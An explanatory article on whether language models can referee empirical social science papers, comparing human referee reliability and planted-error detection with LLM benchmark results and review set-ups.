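# How Reliable Are Language Models as Referees of Empirical Social Science?

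## What does a referee of an empirical social science paper have to check?

In peer review, an academic journal sends a submitted paper to specialists, called referees, who write a report and advise the editor whether to publish. Referees mostly work unpaid and anonymously, and editors find them harder to recruit than they once did. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues) cites a study of five Elsevier journals where the share of invitations that referees accepted fell from 43.6% in 2010 to 30.9% in 2017. Meanwhile, the number of submitted papers is growing. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) notes that submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose 42% after the release of ChatGPT. More than 30% of the journal's referee reports now show some use of AI.

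Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a referee report in a few minutes. An LLM referee is a language model, alone or inside a larger program, that is asked to criticise, check or rate a paper. How good it is depends a lot on the task, because refereeing includes several kinds of work that have little in common.

### From concept to conclusion

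Empirical social scientists start with a concept, such as trust or democracy. They choose a measure for it, gather data from a sample under some design, analyse the data, report the resulting numbers and draw a conclusion. A mistake at any step can invalidate the conclusion, so a referee has to check them all.

A construct is the abstract concept that researchers want to study, and construct validity is the degree to which a measure (or an experimental manipulation) captures the construct that the authors name. For example, if a researcher measures trust by asking people whether they would lend a neighbour money, rich respondents may say yes more often than poor ones regardless of what they think of the neighbour, so the measure partly captures wealth. The concept itself can also be inconsistent, as when authors use "democracy" to mean elections on one page and civil liberties on the next.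 A paper may also omit the information needed to judge a measure. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 planted errors, which are flaws inserted on purpose to count how many a referee finds, into ten psychology papers. From one paper, Litvak deleted the sentence explaining how the authors had calculated their main outcome, which introduced no false statement but made the measure impossible to judge.

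A referee has to check whom the results apply to. If the respondents are students at one university, the referee asks why anyone else should be expected to respond the same way. The referee also checks which groups the design compares, when they were measured, and who or what decided which group each person was in. What the design has to show depends on the kind of claim. W. W. Norton's *Three Claims, Four Validities*, a chapter of a psychology textbook, sorts claims into frequency, association and causal claims, and includes headlines for practice. "Most Students Don't Know When News Is Fake" is a frequency claim. "Countries with More Butter Have Happier Citizens" is an association claim, which requires only that butter and happiness go together across countries. "Pretending to Be Batman Helps Kids Stay on Task" is a causal claim. It requires a comparison in which the pretending is the only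 systematic difference between the children, which researchers usually get by assigning the children at random. If the keenest children chose to pretend, the design can't support the causal claim, though it might still support a weaker one.

Faults in the analysis are often technical. Authors use a test whose assumptions don't hold, treat ten answers from one person as if they came from ten people, or leave out a step. In another of the ten papers, Litvak removed a statistical transformation that meta-analysis, the pooling of results from earlier studies, requires. Another kind of fault is selection, where authors try many analyses and report the one that came out well. But honest analysts also get different results. The New York Times (2026) reported on SCORE, a large project that rechecks published findings in the social and behavioural sciences. Five teams worked on each study, and all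 five got roughly the original result in only about 57% of the trials. So a referee has to check whether the analysis is wrong and whether another reasonable analysis would have given a different answer.

A referee also has to check the reported numbers, which can be wrong even when the analysis was sound. The abstract may give a different percentage from the table, or the shares in a table may add up to more than 100%. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors like these in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. A referee can catch them by reading the paper closely and checking the arithmetic. Other errors show up only in a computational reproduction, which means re-running the analysis on the original data to see whether it gives the reported numbers. The referee needs the replication package to do this, meaning the data and code that authors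 publish with a paper. When the SCORE researchers ran the original authors' code for 143 papers, about 9% of the results were completely different from those reported and another 14% were only roughly the same.

Finally, a referee has to check the conclusions for unsupported claims, which are statements that the paper's own data, design or cited sources do not justify. Examples include describing a correlation as a causal effect, generalizing to "workers" from a study of one firm, and claiming "no effect" when the sample was too small to detect one. Misused citations also count as unsupported claims. The citation errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted range from slightly misquoting a value to reporting the opposite of what the cited authors concluded.

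Psychologists describe most of these checks with four terms that Cook and Campbell brought together in 1979. W. W. Norton's *Interrogating the Three Claims Using the Four Big Validities*, from the same textbook, lists them as construct, external, statistical and internal validity, which correspond roughly to the measure, the sample, the analysis and the design. Psychological Science's *Submission Guidelines* require authors to be frank about the limits on the validity of their work, including its construct and internal validity. *Credibility Beyond Replicability*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, argues for attending to all four, since psychologists have recently focused much of their effort on whether findings replicate, that is, whether a new study gets the same result. A finding can replicate despite a bad measure, because a question about lending money that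 partly captures wealth in one sample will do so again in the next.

The checks also differ in what the referee needs. Comparing an abstract with a table requires only the manuscript, while re-running an analysis also requires the data and code. To judge a measure, a referee has to know the subject, including what other researchers have learned about the survey question, how respondents understand it, and which alternatives exist. To notice a missing sentence, a referee needs an idea of what a complete paper would contain.

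### The remote-work paper

An invented example will help distinguish these checks. Two researchers survey 800 office workers once, through an online panel in one country. They measure wellbeing with a single question, answered from 0 to 10: "How satisfied are you with your working life at present?" The 320 who work from home at least three days a week average 7.1, and the other 480 average 6.6. The difference of 0.5 points has a standard error of about 0.14 and is statistically significant (p < 0.001). The researchers title their paper "Remote work increases wellbeing" and advise employers to offer more remote work.

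The arithmetic is correct, and anyone with the data file would get 0.5 again. The flaws lie elsewhere:

- One question stands in for wellbeing, and it asks only about working life.
- The survey took place once, so nobody knows how satisfied the remote workers were before they began working from home.
- Nobody assigned the workers to home or office at random.
- The panel covers office workers in one country, while the title has no such limit.
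- The verb "increases" states a cause.

### The jobs inside the word "refereeing"

In *A scoping review on the roles and tasks of peer reviewers*, Glonti, Cauchi and colleagues reduced 2,026 statements about what referees of biomedical journals should do to 73 distinct tasks. Of these, 36 concern the content of particular sections of the manuscript, and four concern the recommendation. Referees and editors seem to disagree about which tasks matter most. Glonti and colleagues mention a study of clinical-trial papers in which the tasks that referees thought most important did not match the ones that editors most often requested. The social sciences may weigh the tasks differently, but their referees probably have a long list too.

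We can assess a machine on a shorter list of tasks: finding errors, judging whether the evidence supports the claims, rating the importance of the work, advising the authors, and recommending a decision. These tasks lead to different judgments of the remote-work paper. A referee will find no errors in the numbers but will object that the evidence doesn't support the word "increases". The topic could still be important, since many employers want to know the answer. Useful advice might be to survey the same people again in six months, or just to change the title. The recommendation depends on the journal, because an editor who has room for one submission in twenty will also reject sound papers.

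In *How to Write an Effective Referee Report*, Berk, Harvey and Hirshleifer (2017) call importance perhaps the hardest thing a referee has to assess. They asked former editors of six leading economics and finance journals what goes wrong in refereeing. One editor told them that most submissions were "correct", so the decision often came down to whether the question was of broad interest and whether the paper went far enough beyond earlier work. Their main complaint is that referees exaggerate small blemishes into major flaws to look clever. They want every report to separate the problems that make the paper unpublishable, each supported by an argument, from optional suggestions. By that standard, a report can be right in every comment and still be bad advice if the author cannot tell which comments matter.

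Some people already split the jobs in practice. *Writing a referee report*, a set of course notes by Barseghyan, Molinari and Vilhuber (2025), gives a report two purposes, to help the editor decide and to help the authors improve the paper. The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research but publishes no papers itself, asks its referees for ratings and for a discussion of the main claims, methods and assumptions. Its *Conventional guidelines for referee reports* do not ask for accept-or-reject advice.

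Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, score finance papers separately for originality, significance, correctness and exposition, and then looked at which papers appeared in the top three finance journals within two years. The scores for correctness and exposition predicted publication, but those for originality and significance did not. A single overall score would have hidden this difference. Publication in three journals is a narrow measure, though, and it reflects the tastes of their editors.

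*Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) criticises this kind of bundling. Hullman examined 23 recent papers on AI and the evaluation of science and listed what their authors want machines to check. The checks include whether the code reproduces the reported estimates, whether each conclusion can be traced to a piece of evidence, whether the researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance, whether results survive other analysis choices, and whether the work is new. Hullman separates integrity checks, which establish that a paper is what it claims to be (no fake citations, no plagiarism, numbers that reproduce), from judgements of scientific value. Failing an integrity check counts seriously against a paper, but passing one is weak evidence that the research is any good. The remote-work paper illustrates this, since its numbers reproduce perfectly.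 Hullman objects to developers who move from the first kind of check to the second and call the result "quality".

### Ways to set up an LLM referee

The simplest LLM referee is a chatbot given a manuscript and a short request. Zubeldia and colleagues asked in one sentence for a report like one a journal referee would write. Lu and colleagues used three sentences, which asked the model to review the paper for a finance journal, write a report with a recommendation, and give the scores. They reasoned that a busy referee with no special skill would type this. Because a model's answer varies somewhat each time, they ran every paper four times in separate sessions and averaged the scores.

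A tuned prompt spells out what to look for. The long version in Zubeldia and colleagues' tests was 978 lines. On the astrophysics papers, it raised the share of planted errors that Claude Opus 4.7 found from 37% to 53%, while GPT-5.5 found about 61% with either prompt. Long instructions evidently help some models far more than others, and they don't help with every task. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the guide by Berk and colleagues to read before each paper, but the model's scores for originality and significance still did not help predict publication.

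Without web search, a model has to rely on what it retained from training to judge whether a cited paper supports a sentence. Users can add search to a tuned prompt, which, as Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out, lets the model look up the source and compare claims with the published literature. For the remote-work paper, that literature would include earlier studies on how people answer single questions about satisfaction.

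Other LLM referees are programs that call a model many times, in stages. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compares several. OpenAIReview, which is from the Chicago Human+AI Lab and not the company OpenAI, splits a paper into passages and has the model read them one at a time, along with the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the definitions, assumptions and claims so far. This lets the model detect on page 30 that a term has changed meaning since page 4. The model is told to check whether the surrounding text already answers a concern before raising it, and a final step merges duplicate comments. Another program, coarse, gives each section to a separate agent, adds an agent that reviews the whole paper, and ends with an editorial pass that removes duplicates and weak comments.

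Some of these programs check their findings with something other than a language model. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, checks mathematical statements with computer algebra software, tests the consistency of numbers with Python code, and fetches cited papers to compare them with the text that cites them. These checks suit some links of the chain better than others. Code can detect percentages that add up to 104, but there is no comparable routine for establishing that a question about working life fails to capture wellbeing.

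The most flexible set-up is an agent, a model that repeatedly picks a step, carries it out with a tool, and uses the result to decide what to do next. Zubeldia and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could open files, write and run Python, and fetch papers from a public archive. Unlike Skepthical, the agent does not have to run any particular check. An agent given a replication package can attempt a computational reproduction, which a model that sees only the manuscript cannot do.

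Commercial services such as Refine.ink and Reviewer3 do not disclose how they work, so outsiders can only test the output. In Litvak's tests, a review cost less than half a cent with the cheapest model, 30 cents with GPT-5.5 and about $50 with Refine.ink.

### Recall, precision and agreement

Recall is the share of a paper's errors, original or planted, that a referee finds. Precision is the share of the referee's reported problems that are actual errors, and a false alarm is a reported problem that is not. Suppose a researcher plants ten errors in a paper and a referee reports twenty problems. Six are planted errors, nine are errors that were already in the paper, and five are false alarms. Recall on the planted errors is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

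Recall is the easier one to measure, because whoever planted the errors has a list of them. Someone still has to decide whether a vaguely worded comment refers to a given error, and when there are thousands of comments, researchers usually use an LLM judge, a language model that scores reviews or matches them against the planted errors. Zubeldia and colleagues took a vote among three judges from different companies, and it was unanimous in 93.5% of cases. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but judges can make the same mistakes, and the researchers compared the judging with a human annotator on only one paper.

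Measuring precision takes more labour. Litvak did not measure it, because the original papers had uncatalogued faults of their own. An expert would have had to check every comment, and GPT-5.5 alone produced 512 on the ten papers in one of its configurations. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran every referee on a copy of each paper with no planted errors, then had models and software examine the definite errors it reported there. Precision depends on the papers too. When they contain fewer real errors, false alarms make up a larger share of the errors the same referee reports.

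Recall and precision both need a known right answer. For a question like "should the journal publish this?" there is none, and researchers look at inter-rater agreement instead, meaning how closely independent referees of the same paper agree. The raw percentage misleads here, since two referees who reject most papers will often agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

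If two referees each accept 30% of papers and decide independently, both will accept 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the papers and both will reject 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so they will agree on 58% by chance. If they actually agree on 65%, their kappa is (0.65 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.07 / 0.42, or about 0.17. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so these referees are about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Porsdam Mann and colleagues also quote 0.17 as the average for human referees of journal manuscripts.

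Kappa in this form suits categories such as accept and reject. For scores on a scale, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers and not from disagreement about the same paper:

intraclass correlation = variance between papers / (variance between papers + variance within papers)

If the variance between papers is 1 and the variance among referees of the same paper is 2, the intraclass correlation is 1/3. Averaging the scores of three independent referees reduces the referee variance to 2/3 and raises the correlation to 0.6, so readers need to know whether a published correlation describes one referee or the mean of several. Some versions of the measure also count a referee who is always a point harsher than the rest as disagreeing, while others do not.

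The spread of scores across papers matters as much as the gap between referees' scores. GPT-4o's overall scores for the finance papers in Lu and colleagues' sample averaged 81.9 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 2.4. If two reports score the same paper 80 and 83, the gap is small on a 100-point scale but larger than the standard deviation across those papers.

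## How reliable are human referees?

The obvious standard for an LLM referee is how well human referees review the same kind of paper. Human referees are less reliable than most people outside academia would expect. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, list low agreement between referees and failure to detect major errors among the well-known problems of human review.

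### How often referees agree

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) was the first meta-analysis of agreement between journal referees. It pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean kappa was 0.17 and the mean intraclass correlation was 0.34, so only about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between papers.

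The true figure may be lower still, because larger studies found less agreement. Bornmann and colleagues' model predicts a reliability of 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts and 0.34 for a study of 500. They suspect publication bias, with journals publishing small studies if they report high agreement but requiring a large sample if they report low agreement. When they used a method that gives large studies much more weight, the mean reliability dropped to 0.23.

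Bornmann and colleagues did not find that social scientists agree less than chemists, even though chemists share more theory. Over half of the reliability coefficients in their comparison (23 of 44) came from the social sciences, and the studies they pooled include ones of the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*, *American Psychologist* and *Law and Society Review*. But only three coefficients came from economics or law, too few to say much about economists. The analysis also treats the social sciences as one group, so it gives no separate average for psychology or political science.

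Grant reviewers are no more reliable. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences and 0.19 in the sciences, but also a study that got 0.80 with a more complicated model of the review process.

### Averaging two or three referees

Editors seldom rely on one report. If referees' errors are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k referees, where r is the reliability of one:

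reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.34, the average of two referees' scores has a reliability of 0.68 / 1.34, or about 0.51, and the average of three has a reliability of 1.02 / 1.68, or about 0.61. An editor who wanted 0.80 would need eight referees. If the lower estimate of 0.23 is right, the reliability with three referees is only 0.47. The noise in individual referees' scores also limits how closely an LLM's scores can match those of a single referee, however good the model is.

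A more reliable average is more repeatable, but not necessarily more correct. If everyone in a field undervalues replication studies, the average of eight referees will undervalue them too.

Referees probably disagree partly because journals send them one paper at a time, which leaves them little to compare it with. Bornmann and colleagues describe an alternative that other researchers tried, in which a few paid experts each read every grant proposal in their subfield. Their ratings of the applicants had a reliability of 0.88, with an average of 4.3 readers per proposal. By the formula, that corresponds to about 0.63 for a single reader, nearly twice the figure for journal referees. These readers were also more expert than ordinary reviewers, though, which may explain part of the difference.

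### Two committees for the same papers

Authors care about the decision as well as the scores. The best-known tests of decisions come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference where several referees report on each paper and a more senior "area chair" recommends whether to accept it. Machine learning is quite different from sociology, but the experiments are unusually well controlled.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first NeurIPS consistency experiment, which they ran as the conference's chairs in 2014. They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, and 166 papers completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (26%). Disagreement was higher among the accepted papers. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, and each rejected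 about half of the papers the other had accepted.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 repeat of the experiment with 882 papers. Neither committee knew that a second copy of each paper existed. The committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), and 50.6% of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers, and each would have rejected about 77% of the papers the other accepted.

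These figures correspond to a kappa of 1 − 0.230 / 0.351, or about 0.34, which is twice the average that Bornmann and colleagues found for individual referees. This is a modest gain, given that nearly every paper had at least three referees, a reply from the authors, a discussion and an area chair.

Selective venues may do worse. NeurIPS selects a small share of its papers for talks and other special attention. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that the chairs also considered how broadly interesting a paper was, which makes the choice more subjective. Top economics journals choose papers in much the same way.

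To find out why the committees disagreed, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs the other committee's reviews and got answers about 99 of the 203 disputed papers. The chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of the answers, stood by their own decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in 7%. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or very similar earlier work that the other had missed, so the disagreement came from an oversight rather than a difference in taste.

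To estimate how much of the disagreement was personal opinion, Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as the sum of the paper's quality as all referees see it, the referee's general harshness or generosity, and the referee's particular opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Correcting for harshness would therefore have removed little of the variation, and half of what remained was personal opinion.

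A reliability of 0.50 for one referee implies 0.75 for the average of three, according to the Spearman–Brown formula, but the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55. Referees on the same committee may have influenced each other, which would make their scores more alike than independent judgments would be. If so, the 0.61 calculated above for three journal referees is an upper estimate wherever referees talk to each other.

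Cortes and Lawrence also checked how many citations the papers had seven years later. The referees' scores had no correlation with citations among the accepted papers, but did among the rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the referees were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, and accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to find. Still, the result fits many authors' complaint that getting into a top journal rather than the next one down is mostly luck.

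They also warn that two committees would agree perfectly and still be wrong if both accepted the papers with the most references. The same warning applies to machines.

### What referees miss

Planting errors in a paper tests referees without relying on taste, because the experimenters know what is wrong with it. Most of the well-known tests of human referees come from medicine. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*) reported that they had inserted eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to several hundred of the journal's referees. Those who replied mentioned two of the eight on average, and nobody mentioned more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names from referees nor asking referees to sign their reports changed the number they found.

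Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, later used this test to argue that peer review doesn't work. Trisha Greenhalgh, who had been one of the referees, and Wells both disputed his argument in letters to *Times Higher Education*. Greenhalgh had told the journal that the paper contained fatal flaws, listed three of them, and offered a fuller list, which the editors never requested. On this account, the experimenters counted only the flaws that referees wrote down, which were fewer than the flaws they noticed. The social scientists King and Worthington similarly mention journal referees who look for a fatal flaw on page 3 so that they can stop reading.

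Also in 1998, William Baxt and colleagues sent about 200 referees of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an invented report of a migraine drug trial, with ten major errors. The referees found about a third of them. More worryingly, 68% did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions. The title of the remote-work paper has the same error, and noticing it in the trial report required no special knowledge of migraine.

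Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran the largest of these tests in *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*. They randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* referees to a training session, a package to study at home, or no training. Everyone received the same three papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods (researchers have since tried the papers on LLMs). On average, the referees found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

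Individual referees varied widely around these averages. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later commentary on peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If all the referees had been equally good, chance would have produced a standard deviation of at most about 1.4. So some were much more skilled or careful than others, and the outcome of a submission depends partly on which referees the editor invites.

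The error referees caught most often in Schroter and colleagues' study was biased randomisation, where the way researchers assign patients to treatments favours one group. Over 60% of the referees who recommended rejection mentioned it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Referees were especially likely to miss errors about the context of the study. This pattern is plausible because medical referees learn to check the randomisation, but few have a routine for asking whether the study made sense in its setting.

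The results also count somewhat against Greenhalgh's explanation. If the low scores came mainly from referees who saw a fatal flaw and stopped, the referees who rejected the paper should have listed the fewest errors. Instead, they listed more than the others, including those who recommended revision and so had good reason to tell the authors what to fix.

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reported that soon after training, two groups of referees found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, against 2.13 in an untrained group. Six months later the benefit had disappeared. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews evidence on health care, examined ten studies of referee training and concluded that it may slightly improve the detection of errors. Emails reminding referees to use a reporting checklist probably have little or no effect.

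A narrower task and a better tool may help referees even though a reminder doesn't. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* tested junior researchers on reports of randomised trials. With some training and an online tool that took them through the reporting rules, they spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process had. But reporting rules only cover what authors should disclose, and a fully reported study can still have a bad design. Readers also struggle to spot discrepancies in a trial report, such as impossible percentages, even when told to look for them.

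These numbers come from medicine and may not carry over to social science. Later researchers have kept using the method in medicine. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, for example, planted ten errors in each of five neurology papers to teach young doctors to review. A political scientist reading a survey experiment may well do better or worse than a *BMJ* referee reading a clinical trial. Medical trials follow a fairly standard format with agreed reporting rules, which ought to make their errors easier to find than those in an interview study. A third of the major errors is therefore a useful rough figure for human recall, but it isn't a measured rate for economics or sociology.

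### Do three referees find three times as much?

If three referees work independently and each finds 27% of the errors, a figure between the results of the two *BMJ* tests, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.39. Together they should find about 61% of the errors.

The real figure is lower, because some errors are easier to see than others. Imagine a paper with ten errors. Two are obvious, and each referee has a 75% chance of finding each one. The other eight are subtle, and the chance is 15%. The average is still 27%, but three referees will find 98% of the obvious errors and 39% of the subtle ones, or about 51% overall. The second and third referees spend much of their effort finding the same obvious errors again. If nobody in the field knows how to spot a certain kind of error, adding referees won't help find it.

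Editors can increase the overlap by inviting referees with the same training, or reduce it by choosing referees with different skills. If the editor picks referees at random, differences in how careful they are don't change the expected total, but they do make it more variable, because some authors will get three careful referees and others three careless ones.

### Judging the result instead of the method

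Even when referees notice a flaw, how heavily they weigh it can depend on whether they like the conclusion. In 1977, the psychologist Michael Mahoney tested this by sending manuscripts to 75 referees of a journal of behavioural psychology. The manuscripts described the same experimental procedure, but some had results that supported the referees' presumed theoretical views, some had results that contradicted them, and others had mixed results or none. The referees agreed poorly with each other, and they were much harsher on manuscripts that contradicted their views, even though the procedure was the same.

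This kind of bias is hard to detect from the reports. A referee who dislikes the finding that remote work raises wellbeing can correctly object that wellbeing was measured with a single survey question. The referee is biased if they would accept the same measure in a paper with the opposite result.

A few years later, two psychologists tested the journals more directly. They took 12 published articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments and replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". They then sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and referees spotted a resubmission, which left nine articles to go through review. The journals rejected eight of them, often for "serious methodological flaws", and 16 of the 18 referees recommended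 against publication.

This experiment can't establish that referees favour famous universities, though people often cite it as proof. The psychologists didn't also resubmit similar articles under prestigious names for comparison. Referees may also have found the articles less new than they had been two years earlier. Ordinary inconsistency could have produced the result without any bias, since these journals rejected about 80% of submissions, and rejecting papers at random at that rate would turn down at least eight out of nine about 44% of the time. That would still reflect poorly on the refereeing, because the same journals had already judged all nine articles good enough to print.

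### In defence of disagreement

Low agreement is less worrying if referees disagree because they know different things. Suppose an editor sends the remote-work paper to a specialist in survey questions and to a labour economist. The survey specialist objects that a question about working life doesn't measure wellbeing, and recommends a revision. The economist suspects that satisfied employees find it easier to get permission to work from home, and recommends rejection. This counts as a disagreement when kappa is calculated, but both objections are reasonable, and the editor learns more from them than from two identical reports. Bornmann and colleagues quote two researchers who defend disagreement in this way. Bailar sees too much agreement as a sign that some referees are redundant, and Langfeldt suggests that a panel with low agreement may represent a wide range of views about what good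 research is.

Referees of the same paper seem to notice different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) split the published referee reports on 82 natural and health science papers in *Nature* and its sister journals into separate criticisms. By one measure, the overlap between two human referees of the same paper was about 3%. By another, one referee raised about 26% of the points that the other had raised. Low overlap gives authors more comments to work with, but it also means that any single referee leaves out most of what a colleague would have said.

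Differences in expertise probably explain only a small part of the disagreement, though. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. They looked at factors including reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise, and most of the effects were small. If differences in background were the main cause of disagreement, similar reviewers should have agreed much more than dissimilar ones. The NeurIPS chairs' answers suggest that many decisions are split because a lot of papers are close to the acceptance threshold.

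The statistics are also disputed. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of the German journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*, argues that Cohen's kappa makes referees look worse than they are. Kappa can indeed be low when raw agreement is high. If two referees each accept only 10% of papers, they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, their kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, the same as the average in the meta-analysis. But almost all of that agreement is on rejections. Each referee accepts only a quarter of the papers the other accepts, so the kappa is more informative than the 85% to an author with a good paper.

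A better defence is that editors do more than average the verdicts. At the German journal, they mostly followed the referees when the recommendations were unanimous. When referees disagree, an editor can read their arguments and check them against the paper. If one referee points out that nobody measured the remote workers' wellbeing before they started working from home, the editor can quickly confirm it, and that comment should outweigh two favourable reports that missed the problem. The editor's decision may therefore be better than one based on the average score. But the NeurIPS chairs could weigh arguments too, and each committee still rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

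## How many planted errors do language models find?

The best language models now find almost every planted error in some tests and about 60% in others published the same autumn. Human referees found between a quarter and a third of the errors in the medical tests. The tests were not equally hard, so these percentages alone don't show that the models do better than human referees.

### The CRED benchmark

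*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026), by two economists at the University of Zurich, reports the test that comes closest to everyday social science. It covers policy evaluations, which estimate the causal effect of a tax, subsidy, law or regulation on some outcome. The economists wanted to check 1,000 such papers that AI had written for their project, but they couldn't have people review them all. They needed to find out how many errors an LLM referee would miss before relying on one.

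The study began with a list of what can go wrong in a paper, the CRED codebook (short for Classification of Research Errors and Defects). In its example of a paper to check, the authors say they downloaded panel data from the US Census Bureau, used a two-way fixed effects regression (which allows for permanent differences between places and for shocks that hit all places at once), and found a positive effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each of these statements is either true or false, so a referee who checks it can be right or wrong.

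The codebook is at version 0.92, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott expect to keep revising it. They think it covers the most important errors but don't claim it covers all of them. The benchmark therefore measures recall only on the listed types of error, so a referee could get a perfect score and still miss a problem that isn't in the codebook.

Papers in the main set contain one planted error at a time. In early 2025 the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about 83%, and in July 2026 OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol became the first to reach 99%.

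Finding errors also became cheaper. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott compared 80 configurations to find the cheapest way to reach each level of recall. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest price of finding a fifth of them fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Combinations of models, mostly ones whose weights anyone can download, were especially good value.

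The 99% comes with several qualifications, starting with the number of errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott report that recall drops when a paper contains more than one error, so a second error seems to make the first harder to find. If a referee had a 90% chance of finding each error, independent of the others, it would find both errors in only 81% of two-error papers, but its recall would still be 90%. Perhaps the models, like some human referees, search less thoroughly once they have something serious to report. The two-error tests cover 18 configurations and leave out some of the newest models, so we can't assume that 99% holds for papers with several errors, such as the remote-work paper, which has five flaws.

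Referees in the benchmark also give confidence scores, which an editor would like to use to decide which papers need a human reader. That works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that judgments made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the scores too poorly calibrated to show when an editor can safely skip the human review. Even a referee that misses only one error in a hundred is less useful if its confidence scores don't help the editor find the paper with the missed error.

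Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also measured precision, with an expert adjudicating, but for Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when they chose it. The model with 99% recall therefore has no precision figure. Precision matters because a referee can raise its recall by reporting more problems, including doubtful ones.

Finally, they ran ten configurations repeatedly. A recall of 90% could mean that a model finds the same 90 of 100 errors every time, in which case a second run would find nothing new. Or it could mean that the model has a 90% chance of finding each error on each run, in which case two runs combined would find about 99. Litvak's results look more like the first case. Repeating the general-purpose models three times on the psychology papers turned up no additional errors, although Litvak did not change the settings that control how much a model's answers vary.

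### Models and people on the same papers

In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint that compares models with people. They gave 15 language models the papers that Schroter and colleagues had sent to 607 *BMJ* referees. According to a Polish news report, Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, the models found between 53% and 96% of the planted errors, while the people found 27% on average.

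Rust's team also tested the models on papers from 2026 reporting randomised trials, with the same 14 types of error, in case the models had memorised the older papers. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, found 96% of the errors overall and 99% in the newer papers. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), a Russian news report, gives 94% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 86% for GPT-6 Luna. The models averaged between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per review.

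Two language models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, judged the reviews by comparing each one with a fixed answer key, without being told which model had written it. Both judges come from Anthropic, which also makes Opus 5.5, and they might favour reviews that resemble their own writing. The few points between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol are therefore weak evidence about which is better. Favouritism towards Anthropic's models can't explain the gap between models and people, because an OpenAI model scored 94% with the same judges. A more worrying possibility is that the judges gave every model credit for vague comments that the original researchers would not have accepted from a person. But about half of the weakest model's hits would have to be undeserved to bring its score down to 27%.

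The comparison is also a bit unfair to the human referees because, as Geekweek points out, those in 2008 did not know that anyone had planted errors. They wrote ordinary reports and may have left out flaws they noticed, as Greenhalgh did in the earlier *BMJ* test. The 27% is a good estimate of the share of errors that one referee will report to an editor, but it probably underestimates the share that the same referee could find if offered a reward for each one.

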